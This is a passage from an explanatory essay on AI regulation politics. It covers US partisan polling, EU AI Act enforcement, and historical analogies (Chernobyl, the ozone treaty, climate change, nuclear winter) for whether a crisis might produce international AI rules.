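So far voters have divided more over Trump's handling of AI than over AI itself, but that could change. Opinion on climate split after politicians gave voters conflicting signals. In the survey of likely voters, 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, so they may still follow their party's leaders in either direction. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two thirds of voters want regulation and that Democrats have a significant advantage on the issue, which gives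 Democratic candidates a reason to campaign on it.

Rivalry with China is the most likely source of a partisan split over AI regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents disagreed, however, about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind China, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead. A Republican can therefore be as frightened of AI as a Democrat and still oppose limits on it.

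### Laws in Washington and Brussels

Voters' concern has not yet led to a federal law. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most respondents said neither the Trump administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough. By early December Congress had passed neither the Frontier Act nor Anthropic's version. The administration has instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. ABC News projected in November that Democrats would take control of the Senate, but Trump could still veto a new law.

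The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, restricting a model's sale or fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cap what a model can do, so it is more like a safety inspection than a phase-out. It is also too new to show whether it reduces the hazard or would survive governments that disliked it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think European leaders are already moving from safety towards competitiveness, partly because they fear an American backlash.

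### Would a serious incident bring agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argue that foresight alone rarely produces lasting international rules. The United States and China each want to lead in AI, and China would not let foreign inspectors examine secret models. They think rapid agreement may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

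Wilkinson and colleagues' best example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms, led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that governments can also be unprepared for a crisis.

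Other nuclear accidents had less effect on international policy. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island changed American safety rules but produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl had sent fallout across many borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, was ready to draft the conventions. The Montreal Protocol is an exception in the other direction, because governments signed it on the strength of forecasts.

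The conventions adopted quickly after Chernobyl required countries to share information and made it easier to request help, but they didn't require any country to close a reactor. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a duty to report incidents long before it led to limits on training. Even a reporting duty would be harder to agree on if people disputed the cause of the disaster, as they disputed whether the models or the tests were to blame for this year's hacking incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers in advance, so that governments have something to build on.

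### Ozone, climate, nuclear winter or none of them?

The situation with AI today is fairly similar to the ozone dispute of 1986. A few companies make the most advanced models, some of them accept that the danger is real, and voters of both parties want regulation. Evidence from instruments and experiments is accumulating, and the chips come from few enough suppliers that governments could control the supply. The difference is that AI companies have no safer replacement from which they expect to profit.

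That exception is the main reason to compare AI with climate change. A limit on AI would threaten the main business of some powerful companies, and a country that held back alone would fear losing its lead. AI also resembles nuclear winter, because the evidence for the worst outcome comes only from arguments and models, and a government may think the disaster less likely than defeat by a rival. But unlike with climate change, neither industry nor a political party has organised a long campaign to deny the danger of AI.

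A third view is that all these comparisons mislead because AI changes too fast. CFC-12 had the same chemistry throughout the 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, whereas a finding about one AI model may not apply to the next. The attack rates AISI reported, for example, differed greatly between models released in the same year. METR published its November review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. At twice the earlier pace, AI progresses as much in that time as it used to in about seven and a half months.

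The speed of AI development is a good reason not to expect AI policy to follow the ozone timetable, but a weaker reason to ignore the older cases altogether, since companies want to protect their main product however quickly it improves. However, the Montreal negotiators could strengthen their treaty as evidence arrived, while governments may have to write rules for AI models that nobody has yet been able to test.
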